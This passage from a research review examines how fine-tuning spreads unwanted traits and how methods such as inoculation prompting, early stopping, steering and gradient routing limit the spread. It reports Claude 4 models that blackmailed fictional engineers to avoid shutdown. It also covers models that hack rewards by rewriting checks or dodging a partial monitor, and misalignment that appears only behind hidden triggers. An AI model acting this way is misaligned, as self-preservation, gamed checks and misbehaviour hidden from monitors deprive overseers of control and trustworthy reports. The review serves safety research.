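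Several of their experiments support this. An instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code worked against emergent misalignment from insecure code, while a nearly identical instruction that didn't mention the errors did not. In another test, they trained a Qwen model to write in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capitals when told "You are Alice". "You are Bob" then suppressed Spanish about as well as a direct request for Spanish, but "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals. The instruction seems to work through whatever the model already associates with it.

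*Inoculation Prompting* by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), a second paper with the same main title, found that instructions that brought out a trait more strongly before training generally suppressed it better afterwards. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four tests. In a fifth, none of the instructions made the original model cheat on coding problems, probably because it had only been pretrained and didn't follow instructions. Inoculation still reduced cheating there, which is hard to explain by surprise alone.

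The model may instead learn the trait but tie it to the instruction, so that the trait no longer shows when the instruction is removed. Both could happen at once. The difference matters because a trait the model hardly learned is gone, while one tied to the instruction may return when those words appear again.

### Results on other data

Wichers and colleagues tested the method on four datasets that each taught something useful along with a fault:

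| Model and training data | Unwanted trait | Instruction during training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 7B: programs that pass only the test shown | Cheating | Write code that fails on other inputs | More correct programs and less cheating; two of four instructions beat the original model |
| Llama 3 8B: restaurant reviews in which any mention of ambience goes with a high rating | Rating by topic | Rate reviews that mention ambience higher | The best instruction recovered most of the lost accuracy |
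| Gemma 2B: maths questions in which the user's proposed answer is always right | Agreeing with wrong answers | The user's answer is correct | Less agreement, usually with slightly worse maths |
| Qwen 2 7B: persuasive but abusive replies from Reddit | Abuse | Write a mean reply | Four of five instructions reduced abuse more than a safety instruction at use did |

The wording of an instruction can greatly affect how well it works. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced agreement with wrong answers, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the method much less effective. Adding the instructions to data without the fault did not significantly harm the skills being taught, although one model became worse at following instructions generally.

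To reduce emergent misalignment, Tan and colleagues used one instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", on three datasets: insecure code, cheating, and unpopular tastes in art and music. The instruction greatly reduced broad misalignment in all three cases, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. The researchers also tested the method against a planted trigger by mixing 6,000 examples of insecure code that contained a special marker with 6,000 examples of secure code that didn't. An instruction that mentioned only "an unusual token" largely stopped the marker from causing misalignment, so a developer wouldn't need to know what the marker was or which examples contained it.

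### Behaviour that hides behind a trigger

Standard tests use ordinary questions, so they can't show whether a trait has gone or now appears only when a prompt resembles the training data or its instructions. Misaligned behaviour that appears only with such prompts is called conditional misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested for it after each of the common remedies.

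They first mixed the insecure code from the original study with ordinary helpful chat, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the mixture, and asked the usual eight questions. Then they repeated the questions with a system prompt telling the model to write its answer as a Python string, which made the prompt look like the training data. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

| Insecure code in the mixture | GPT-4o, plain question | GPT-4o, code format | GPT-4.1, plain question | GPT-4.1, code format |
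|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers in the code format before fine-tuning, so the format alone doesn't cause the misalignment. Cutting the share of insecure code in the training data from 90% to 20% lowered GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers by less than three percentage points, and some misalignment remained even at 5%. The answers were as broadly harmful as in the original study, not just insecure code where it didn't belong.

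This fits the idea that training favours the rule that is simplest to describe. Once the data includes good chat examples, "be malicious" no longer fits it well, and the next simplest rule may be "be malicious when the prompt looks like code" rather than "write insecure code". In that case, mixing in good examples makes the model misbehave in fewer situations, but its misbehaviour in those situations is just as broad.

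The trigger can be a topic as well as a format. Dubiński and colleagues wrote recipes that contained a poisonous ingredient if the dish was fish and were harmless otherwise. After training on a mixture with 20% poisoned recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions and did as well as the original model on a test of truthfulness. But when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip. For a question about how to make a quick buck "in the maritime industry", the rate was 4.3%. These rates are low, and the researchers selected the questions to illustrate the effect, but few testers would think to ask about fishing trips.

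Training on good examples afterwards worked much better than mixing. After further training on 10,000 ordinary chats, a GPT-4o model that had learned from insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time in the code format, compared with about 65% for such a model in a coding context without the extra training. The 0.41% is roughly 10 answers out of 2,400, most of them to two of the eight questions. Dubiński and colleagues count this as another failure because the rate is about ten times the rate for plain questions, but it would be a successful repair for many purposes.

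Models from larger training runs may be harder to repair. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic's study of reward hacking found that later safety training on chats removed misalignment in chat tests but left up to 70% of it in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

### Instructions as triggers

In the same study, Dubiński and colleagues tested models trained on the educational version of the insecure code, which hadn't caused broad misalignment in the original tests. When the test questions used language like that in the training data, about preparing a class and legitimate purposes, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. Models trained on secure code gave almost none with the same wording. GPT-4o, the model in the original experiment, reached only 0.3%, so the original finding holds up fairly well for GPT-4o but not for its successor, GPT-4.1.

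Inoculation also left triggers that were more surprising. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction, then tested it with other system prompts. It gave misaligned answers under harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", while the original model and one trained on secure code did not. This is good evidence that the model had learned the trait and linked it to system prompts of roughly that kind. An instruction to be evil would have been a poor test, because a model could give misaligned answers simply by following it.

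The most striking case used the 90 innocent facts that match Hitler's biography, each paired with an unusual formatting request, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. Models trained without inoculation gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when the prompt included the formatting request. Inoculating them with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training almost eliminated this in nine of ten runs. But when that instruction was in the prompt after training, the rate was close to 100%.

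Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often made models take on the Hitler persona again. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so in 90% of answers. After a differently worded inoculation, only instructions very close to its wording still worked as triggers, so the problem depends heavily on which instruction the developer chooses.

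Two features of the training data made the triggers weaker. The first is that the model wrote the training answers itself. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction to answer wrongly. When they gave the trained model exactly the same instruction, 11.6% of its answers to the usual eight questions were misaligned if GPT-4.1 had written the training answers, compared with 21.6% if a Qwen model had. After training on its own answers, GPT-4.1 also stopped reacting to similar or opposite instructions. DeepSeek-V3.1 benefited in the same way, but a Qwen model with 32 billion weights did not.

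The other feature is reasoning. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate under the exact instruction was 18.4% after training on another model's plain answers, and 3.1% when the training data included that model's reasoning. Training on the reasoning model's answers with the reasoning deleted gave a rate of 6.3%, so much of the drop seems to have another cause. Both features were present when Anthropic found that inoculation reduced misalignment in its own reinforcement learning, which may partly explain why it worked there. However, that experiment didn't test how the model behaves when given the training instruction after training.

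A developer who has the training data can at least search it for likely triggers. The hospital could write test questions that share the system prompt, layout and subject matter of its training examples. It could also test the model with its inoculation instruction, paraphrases of that instruction, and its opposite. This wouldn't help with bad examples that nobody has noticed.

### Replacing the instruction with an add-on

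If the trouble comes from attaching a trait to words in the prompt, one solution is to supply the trait without words. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, do this with LoRA. They first train an add-on, $B_uA_u$, on data that shows only the unwanted trait. They freeze it, attach it to the model, and train a second add-on, $BA$, on the data that mixes wanted and unwanted traits:

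$$h = W_0x + B_uA_ux + BAx$$

The frozen add-on already produces the unwanted trait, so learning it in the second add-on would do little to lower the training loss. To use the model, the developer deletes $B_uA_u$ and keeps the rest. Because no phrase switched the trait on during training, users should have no phrase that triggers it later.

The researchers tested this in three cases where inoculation prompting had left triggers. In one, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights was trained on dangerous advice about extreme sports to teach it to speak French, the wanted trait. The researchers tried system prompts that negated the inoculation instruction, copied its structure, reused its keywords or mentioned the subject of the training data. Inoculation prompting left the model misaligned under many of these. The basic add-on left no new triggers in any of the three cases. An automated auditor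 also found none after holding 20 conversations with each model and keeping the most harmful prompts. The researchers call that search weak evidence, since it could have missed a trigger.

The method also works on traits that an instruction can't bring out. In one experiment, all the training answers were in French and in a cipher that the original model couldn't write. With the add-on, the model learned some French without reliably learning the cipher. Inoculation prompting didn't stop the model from learning the cipher.

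The main drawback of the frozen add-on is that the model learns less of what the developer wants. Averaged over nine cases, the basic version suppressed unwanted traits strongly but preserved wanted ones less well than inoculation prompting. Riché and colleagues built two variants that adjust the add-on's strength during training. Both preserved more of the wanted traits, but the one that preserved the most also left clear triggers in two of the three cases, though these were weaker than the ones inoculation prompting left. The averages are too uncertain to show how large any advantage over the older methods is.

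### Training the trigger away

Consistency training makes a model answer the same way with and without some addition to the prompt. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied it to models that had already gone through inoculation. They collected 200 answers from the inoculated model without the inoculation instruction, when it behaved well, and then used ordinary supervised fine-tuning to train it to give the same answers with the instruction in place.

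Three models with 8 to 32 billion weights had been fine-tuned on dangerous sports advice with an inoculation instruction. When the instruction was restored, 28.9% to 40.4% of their answers were misaligned. Consistency training brought the rate close to zero, with or without the instruction. Further training on 200 ordinary examples gave only a partial improvement, so the benefit of consistency training didn't come simply from more training.

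Gautam and colleagues also tried 17 other system prompts, including paraphrases and indirect descriptions of a character. Models trained on sports advice had misalignment rates of at most 3% on all the paraphrases and indirect prompts. Models trained on bad medical or financial advice did similarly well, except under the strongest general prompts of the "malicious, evil" kind. The main test used only five answers to each of eight questions, so it is hard to tell a rate of a few percent from zero.

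This is the most complete repair of a known trigger so far, but the developer has to know roughly what the trigger is. That is easy after inoculation, because the developer wrote the instruction. It is much harder when bad examples have got into the training data unnoticed, as with the fish recipes. The method also copies whatever the model does without the trigger, so it would spread any fault in those answers.

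Consistency training can also have side effects. In a separate experiment, Gautam and colleagues trained a Gemma model to stay calm when a user kept rejecting its answers. The model then became more likely to take on a harmful character when the character's description came after the question. Its average alignment score in that test fell from 77.8 to 48.0 out of 100.

### Preparing the model in advance

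A developer could also give the model an explanation for bad examples before it sees any. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried this during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. They invented a word for a quarantine mode and wrote documents about AI systems that misbehave in this mode, for research, but behave well outside it. Because ordinary prompts don't contain the word, it should separate behavior inside the mode from behavior outside it more cleanly than an English instruction would.

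They trained a Nemotron model with 120 billion weights on 300 million tokens of these documents and an equal number of tokens from its original pretraining data. After teaching it to chat, they fine-tuned it on about 18,000 pieces of risky advice, with a system prompt that placed it in quarantine mode. They used some versions of the advice in German, in capitals or in the style of Shakespeare to test whether harmless features would still carry over. These features did carry over, though capitals and poetic style did so less well than with inoculation prompting.

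The boundary leaked. None of the prompts in the table below contains the invented word.

| Model and system prompt at use | Risky advice | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Without the documents, ordinary prompt | 49% | 41% |
| With the documents, ordinary prompt | 21% | 17% |
| With the documents, "in sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
| With the documents, "in simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
| With the documents, "in quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |

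The English word "quarantine" therefore removed nearly all the benefit. None of these prompts caused more than 2% misalignment before the fine-tuning on risky advice, so the model had learned during that training to treat similar words as part of the context for bad behaviour.

With ordinary inoculation prompting, the model gave less risky advice than it did with the documents and showed about the same broader misalignment, and the method took far less work. The documents did better in one reinforcement learning experiment that rewarded dangerous advice. The most varied set prevented broad misalignment in every run, while inoculation prompting failed in at least one. But when the reward also depended on following formatting instructions, the documents left misalignment that depended partly on those instructions, which inoculation prompting mostly avoided.

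The method is also hard to tune. It didn't work consistently in a model with 30 billion weights and had mixed effects in one with 550 billion. Using 1.8 billion tokens of documents instead of 300 million made the 120-billion-weight model worse, possibly because it retained the misbehaviour in the documents better than the condition attached to it.

### Teaching the reasons

The methods so far are meant to stop a bad change from spreading. Developers also need good changes to spread far enough that a model trained on a few situations behaves well in situations its training examples don't cover. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to do this after Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down.

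Researchers tested how often Claude Sonnet 4 would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They then fine-tuned it on different data.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
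| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on examples of good behaviour alone helped surprisingly little, even though the examples closely resembled the tests. In the advice data, the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only discussed it, so this data resembled the tests least, but it worked best for its size. The model trained on the advice data also did better in a broader assessment than the models trained on dilemmas like those in the tests.

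Training on dilemmas like those in the tests can also make the tests a poor guide to the model's behaviour elsewhere, a problem similar to the one with mixing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received such training and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations very unlike its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which didn't have this training.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions. Their comparisons only partly support this, because the data that worked better also differed in other ways. For the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character the company intends Claude to have. Without this step the misalignment rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training. But rewriting can change the advice as well as the explanation, and the experiment doesn't separate the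 two effects. The hospital could reasonably write refusals that explain why a pharmacist needs to know the patient's other medicines before discussing a dose. Such refusals might carry over better to questions in Spanish or inside a long message, though nobody has tested that.

Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI characters who behave well. A large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The researchers hoped that once a model had learned a detailed picture of Claude's character, training it on a few of the traits would bring out the rest, as happened with the invented characters in *Behavioral Couplings*. Models learned the constitution's content better from the documents than from the same material written as questions and answers.

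The improvement also lasted through reinforcement learning, whereas Korbak and colleagues found that the effects of such documents often disappeared with further training. Anthropic's test was fairly easy, because the reinforcement learning itself rewarded harmless behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues cite *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), by Chloe Li, Price and colleagues, as further evidence that training before fine-tuning can shape what a model learns later.

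Kutasov and colleagues don't expect any of this to stop a model from learning to cheat when its rewards encourage cheating. Good conduct, like bad conduct, can also depend on a cue. In one of the sabotage tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude. Even Claude Opus 4.5 answered differently when asked what "Claude" believes than when asked what "you" believe, so some of what it had learned about Claude's character still depended on the name.

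## Can limiting what the training updates keep a change narrow?

Besides improving the data and instructions a model reads during training, a developer can restrict the training itself by adjusting its settings, stopping it early, or controlling which weights and internal features it can change. Settings such as the learning rate are the easiest to adjust, but they seem to reduce spillover mostly by making the model learn less.

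### Ordinary settings

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion weights on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports. They varied the learning rate over six orders of magnitude. For some models they also varied the LoRA rank, the amount of data, the length of training and the weight decay, which is a penalty that pulls weights towards zero. Then they measured how often each model gave unsafe advice on the subject it had been trained on, and how often it did so on other subjects, such as cooking and home repairs. The two rates were related by roughly

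$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

Here $p_{\text{in}}$ is the rate on the trained subject and $p_{\text{out}}$ is the rate on another subject. The probit function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted separately for each pair of subjects.

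Suppose $\beta$ is 0.6, close to the slope from medicine to home repairs, and $\alpha$ is −0.5, an invented value. A model that gives unsafe medical advice 84% of the time then gives unsafe home-repair advice 54% of the time. If a lower learning rate reduces the medical rate to 50%, the home-repair rate falls to 31%. Reducing the home-repair rate to 14% requires a medical rate of 16%, which means the model has hardly learned its task.

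For each pair of subjects, models from different families fell on roughly the same line, and changing most settings only moved a model along it. In a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, changing the LoRA rank or the weight decay changed the slope by at most 0.13. This agrees with earlier evidence that a small update doesn't necessarily have narrow effects.

The line is less reliable as a forecast. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted it to four of the models and predicted the fifth, the typical error for unsafe advice was about 10 percentage points. In 7 of 50 such tests, the line did worse than using the fifth model's own average. "Outside" also means something fairly close here, namely bad advice on another subject. The study doesn't show that the line holds for praise of Nazi ideology or a wish to enslave humans.

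### Training only the last layers

The choice of which layers to train did change the slope. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three consecutive layers, unsafe advice spread less if those layers were at the end of the model. For spread from medicine to home repairs, the slope was 0.63 for the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three. The slope was lower for the last three layers in all ten pairs of subjects.

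A shallower slope helps only once the model has learned the behaviour well. With the same intercept of −0.5, a model that is unsafe 98% of the time on the trained subject would be unsafe elsewhere about 78% of the time at the steeper slope and 59% at the shallower one. A model that is unsafe 16% of the time on the trained subject would do slightly better at the steeper slope, with 13% elsewhere compared with 19%. The real intercepts differ, so a direct comparison is better evidence. The researchers paired runs that were almost equally unsafe on the trained subject. Training the last layers lowered the unsafe rate outside that subject by a median of only 2 percentage points over all 1,450 comparisons, but by a median of 28 points where both runs were unsafe at least half the time on the trained subject.

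Limiting which layers the training changed didn't keep sycophancy narrow. Whichever layers were trained, models taught to agree with users' mistaken beliefs about law agreed just as readily with mistaken beliefs about finance or sport. Nobody knows why depth matters for unsafe advice but not for sycophancy. The guess that early or middle layers hold the features that make unsafe advice general explains little, because steering was most effective at middle layers and showed no steady change in slope with depth.

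Training only some layers can also narrow changes that a developer wants to be broad. Mukherjee and colleagues trained the 14-billion-weight model to answer questions about English Wikipedia passages, then tested it on other kinds of text and in other languages. The gains carried over less when they trained the later layers. A hospital that trained only the last layers on its refusals might therefore preserve the assistant's other answers, but the assistant might still fail to refuse the dose questions in Spanish.

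### Stopping early

Schreiber and Goldstein looked for a moment in training when a model has learned its task but isn't yet misaligned. They saved copies of their models throughout training on insecure code and counted a copy as safe if its alignment score wasn't significantly worse than that of a model trained for equally long on secure code. In the seven runs that ended in emergent misalignment, the last safe copy had learned 93% of the task on average. The two lowest figures were 75% and 87%.

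Training on bad medical advice gave the opposite result. One of the 12 models was already misaligned in its first saved copy. In the other 11, the last safe copy had between 4% and 72% of the full progress, 39% on average, so stopping early would have lost most of that progress. These percentages aren't strictly comparable with the ones for code, because the researchers measured progress on code by testing for security holes and progress on medical advice by the training loss. But the gap is too large for the difference in measurement to explain all of it.

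Even with the medical data, stopping training early protected behaviour less related to what was being trained. Seven models also became less truthful, but in four of them, the last copy saved before that happened had already made at least 90% of the training progress.

One Qwen model was safe until step 24 of 40 in one run and only until step 12 in another, so the developer has to test each run to find the right stopping point. Finding no significant difference in 720 answers also doesn't rule out a small one. Companies that sell fine-tuning as a service may not give customers intermediate copies of the model. For GPT-4o, Schreiber and Goldstein instead cut the learning rate to 3% of the default, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

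Stopping early can also hide misalignment without preventing it. The researchers gave the safe, early-stopped copies of two models system prompts that asked for bad behaviour. The Qwen model with 235 billion weights then gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, close to the 52% to 53% for the version fully trained on insecure code and well above the 21% to 27% for the version trained on secure code. Early stopping worked better for DeepSeek-V3.1. When told to be evil, its early-stopped copy gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, compared with 74% after full training on insecure code and 36% after training on secure code.

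### Do the two results conflict?

Both studies found that spillover from bad medical advice fell only when the model also learned less of the task. Mukherjee and colleagues didn't train on insecure code, but the other study did, and found that a model could lose the misalignment while keeping nearly all of the task. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Mukherjee and colleagues' largest model also had only 14 billion weights, well below the size at which code had a consistent effect.

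A straight line on the probit scale can also look like a sudden late onset on an ordinary scale. In an invented case with $\alpha = -3$ and $\beta = 1$, the outside rate rises from 0.1% to 6% as the rate on the trained task rises from 50% to 93%. It then jumps to 25% as the trained rate reaches 99%. A developer who stopped at 93% would think the problem came from overtraining, although the same linear relationship held throughout.

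This doesn't fully explain two of the seven runs on insecure code, where the last safe copy had already reached 100% of the final task score. A single line fits those runs only if the model was still learning something that no longer showed up in the score. The results are probably compatible, but nobody has tested the line on large models trained on code, where stopping early works best.

### Blocking a concept during training

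If a developer knows which internal feature causes the trouble, training can leave it out. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes the unwanted concept from the activations while the model trains:

$$h' = h - UU^{\top}h$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations at some point in the model, and the columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that together represent the concept. The product $UU^{\top}h$ is the part of the activations that lies along those directions. Riché and colleagues describe subtracting this part both when the model computes its answer and when training computes the gradients. Strengthening the concept then does little to reduce the training loss. After training, the developer stops subtracting it.

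Schreiber and Goldstein report that the method cut emergent misalignment roughly tenfold in two models with 24 and 32 billion weights. It required a sparse autoencoder for each model and a person to decide which of the autoencoder's features to remove. That person can't always separate the concept from the task. In Nadaf's experiment, removing the persona directions also stopped the model from learning the advice it was trained on.

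Concept ablation did less well in a broader comparison. Riché and colleagues compared it with preventative steering, inoculation prompting and a KL penalty in the nine cases they used to test inoculation adapters. Both the wanted and the unwanted traits tended to spread to new prompts. On average, concept ablation gave a worse trade-off between the two traits than inoculation prompting or preventative steering did. The KL penalty was the worst of the four, even with the best of three strengths picked for each case.

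Riché and colleagues have a reasonable explanation for why such methods look better elsewhere. When a model is trained on narrow bad behaviour, such as giving bad medical advice, and then tested on whether it behaves badly in general, any method that stops it from generalising scores well. Most developers want their training to generalise, and a penalty on all change outside the training data makes that harder. The averages in the comparison are uncertain, and the ranking varied widely between cases.

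### Supplying the trait during training

Preventative steering does roughly the reverse of concept ablation, adding the unwanted trait to the activations during training. It uses a persona vector, a direction that Chen, Arditi and colleagues described in *Persona Vectors* (2025). To get one, a developer collects answers that show a trait and answers that don't, then subtracts the average activations of the second group from those of the first:

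$$v = \bar h_{\text{with trait}} - \bar h_{\text{without}}$$

The developer adds $v$ to the activations during training and stops adding it afterwards. As with inoculation prompting, the aim is to reduce how much training shifts the weights toward the trait.

One advantage of a vector over an instruction is that it doesn't depend on the model complying. Riché and colleagues tested three cases in which no instruction could bring out the unwanted trait, including one where the model refused to write hate speech. Preventative steering worked well in two of them, while inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods.

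The results were poorer in reinforcement learning. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 8 billion weights on a number puzzle where it could earn its reward by cheating. Preventative steering reduced the cheating but didn't stop it. With steering, the model's score on a separate programming test fell from 61% before training to 36% afterward. Training without any safeguard also lowered the score, to 45%, so steering doesn't explain the whole drop. There were only three runs of each kind.

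Steering a model after harmful training only partly repairs it, and has side effects. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), a Llama model with 70 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40.7% of the time after training on risky financial advice. Steering it towards honesty lowered this to 24.2% with one variant and 20.8% with another. On a test of honesty, the steered model scored 79.4% and 74.6%, above the original model's 56.3% before the harmful training. A developer who ran only that test would have missed the remaining misalignment.

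In April 2026, Dubiński and colleagues wrote that training for released models did not commonly include preventative steering or KL penalties against emergent misalignment.

### Routing bad examples into removable weights

The methods above need a description of the unwanted concept or trait. Gradient routing needs only some labelled examples, and it controls which weights those examples can change. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply parts of the gradient by a mask that depends on the example. In the simplest version, a group of weights $\theta_g$ changes by

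$$\Delta\theta_g = -\eta \sum_i m_{i,g}\,\nabla_{\theta_g}\mathcal{L}_i$$

where $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The mask $m_{i,g}$ is 1 if the example may change that group and 0 if it may not. The developer sends the unwanted examples to one group of weights and deletes the group after training.

The advantage of routing labelled examples over discarding them is an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption, in which what the model learns from unlabelled examples of the same kind ends up mostly in the same place. They trained a model so that the word "California" could change only one of its internal dimensions. Afterwards, that dimension was also strongly tied to Oregon, Colorado and Sacramento, which they had not routed. Their explanation is that the routed examples build features that also help the model predict related text. Those features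 lower the error on that text, so training is less likely to build them again elsewhere.

Deleting part of a model can do a lot of damage outside the topic it was meant to remove. In a model with 0.7 billion weights, Cloud and colleagues routed the training updates for 20 words related to virology to chosen weights. Deleting those weights raised the loss by 1.7 on virology texts and by 1.9 on ordinary web text. They then trained the model briefly on web text to repair it, and on two documents to try to bring the virology back. After both steps, the loss on virology texts was 0.18 higher than before the deletion, and the loss on web text was 0.03 higher.

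Later versions do less harm to a model's other abilities. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) set aside particular neurons and attention heads for biology while training a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia. The method needed 6% more computing to reach the same level on other subjects. Relearning biology afterwards took 92 million tokens, about as many as for a model that had never read the biology articles. After the unlearning method RMU, relearning took only 13 million.

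In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave each of four sensitive subjects a removable module, in models with up to 5 billion weights. They scored how much of a subject a model retained as the share of ordinary training that would have reached the same loss. With only half the data labelled, a model with 800 million weights scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 when the researchers only filtered out the labelled texts. With every text labelled, LoRA add-ons trained on top of a filtered model worked about as well as the modules. Both studies apply routing during pretraining, which a hospital that fine-tunes someone else's model can't do. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether later fine-tuning would erode the separation.

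### Routing during fine-tuning

Ward and colleagues brought the method to fine-tuning in order to deal with reward hacking when the monitor catches only some of the cheating:

1. Freeze the original model and add two small sets of neurons to every layer, one to keep and one to discard.
2. Let the model attempt the tasks with both sets switched on.
3. If the monitor flags an answer as cheating, update only the set to discard, at double strength. Otherwise update both.
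4. Alongside this, train the set to keep on its own, using similar tasks in which cheating is impossible.
5. Delete the set to discard.

The usual alternative is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the monitor flags an answer, but this also rewards cheating that the monitor can't detect. With routing, the monitor never affects the reward, so the model gets no extra reward for evading it.

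In the number puzzle, the model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, then submit both its solution and the code that checks it. It could cheat by replacing the check with one that always passes, by removing the rule that each number is used once, or by changing the problem. The monitor detected only the first kind of cheating. Under a penalty, the model stopped replacing the check but removed the rule in about 26% of its answers, so anyone relying on the monitor would have thought the cheating had ended. With routing, the full model replaced the check in up to 38% of its answers. After the deletion, it cheated in 1.6% of its answers, counting every kind, compared with 4.7% before the reinforcement learning. Its score on a version without loopholes was roughly 16 percentage points higher than before training.

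The hidden kinds of cheating didn't appear partly because the model was already earning its reward through the obvious kind, so training did little to push it towards others. This was somewhat lucky. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that routing fails when what the discarded set learns from detected cheating doesn't extend to the undetected kind. Routing can also fail when the model cheats too much during training. In one small experiment with sorting tasks, the model learned to cheat in every answer, which left no honest answers for the other set to learn from, and a plain penalty did slightly better than routing. When only half the number puzzles allowed cheating, inoculation prompting worked as well as routing.

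The largest test used supervised fine-tuning on a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. The training examples were records of coding agents at work. Half of them involved cheating, and the researchers labelled a fifth of those. When told to cheat on 99 new tasks, the trained model never did, while the original model and a model trained only on the honest examples each cheated on about 30%. Without that instruction, nearly all the methods led to little cheating, and routing had no clear advantage. Each result comes from a single run. Ward and colleagues point out that refusing to cheat even when told to may not be desirable, because the model has stopped following an instruction.

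### Editing one fact

The most literal form of precise control is to change a single fact by calculation. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced a method called ROME, which treats one matrix in a middle layer as a lookup table. When the model reads the name of a subject, say the hospital pharmacy, the matrix $W$ receives activations $k$, the key, and produces an output that helps the model recall facts about it. ROME first searches for an output $v$ that makes the model give the new address, then changes the matrix so that $k$ leads to $v$:

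$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k)^{\top}k}$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives exactly $v$. The matrix $C$ records which keys are common in ordinary text, and including it keeps the change's effect on those keys as small as possible. This is the same idea as the narrow update in the two-weight model, applied to one fact.

The edit can succeed and still leave the model inconsistent. If the pharmacy has moved across town, the nearest bus stop and the walking time from the main entrance have changed too, but the edit only concerns the address. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested these consequences, known as ripple effects, in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* and found that editing methods didn't change related facts consistently. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. Spillover is usually a fault, but here the developer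 wants the changes that follow logically from the new fact, and it is difficult to get those without others.

Editing also does better in its own tests than in real use. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) reports a success rate of 38.5% on realistic questions, compared with 96.8% in earlier work, mainly because the earlier tests fed the model the correct answer word by word as it answered. The methods also broke down after about 1,000 edits in a row. Slocum and colleagues similarly found that direct editing worked poorly, while training on thousands of varied documents worked well. A line in the system prompt is probably still the best tool for the pharmacy's address.

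The methods in this section differ most in what a developer has to know before training starts.

| Method | What the developer must know | Cost to the target | Largest model tested (weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping early | Which spillover to test for | Up to a quarter of the task for insecure code, most of it for bad medical advice | 671 billion |
| Training only the last layers | Nothing about the spillover | Wanted changes may carry over less | 14 billion |
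| Concept ablation | The internal directions of the unwanted concept | A worse trade-off than preventative steering, on average | 70 billion |
| Preventative steering | The unwanted trait, with examples that show it and examples that don't | Some of the wanted trait; possibly more in reinforcement learning | 70 billion |
| Gradient routing | How to recognise some of the bad examples | Often some, because deletion can remove useful learning | 32 billion in fine-tuning, 5 billion in pretraining |
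| Direct editing (ROME) | The exact fact and its replacement | Related facts stay out of date | 6 billion in the original work |

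## How much does it cost to add or remove harmful behaviour?

Keeping a change narrow takes good examples, some idea of the likely side effects and a lot of testing. Removing a safeguard takes much less, because the person doing it rarely minds if other behaviour changes too. Both require examples, computation, memory, skill, and access to the model's weights or to a service that will train them.

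### Computation and memory

Full training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. Two go into the model's prediction, two carry the error back through the layers, and two work out how the weight should change. For a model with 8 billion weights, a million tokens (roughly ten novels) therefore take

$$6 \times (8\times10^{9}) \times 10^{6} = 4.8\times10^{16}$$

operations. A chip that manages $4\times10^{14}$ a second finishes in two minutes. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour, that costs ten cents.

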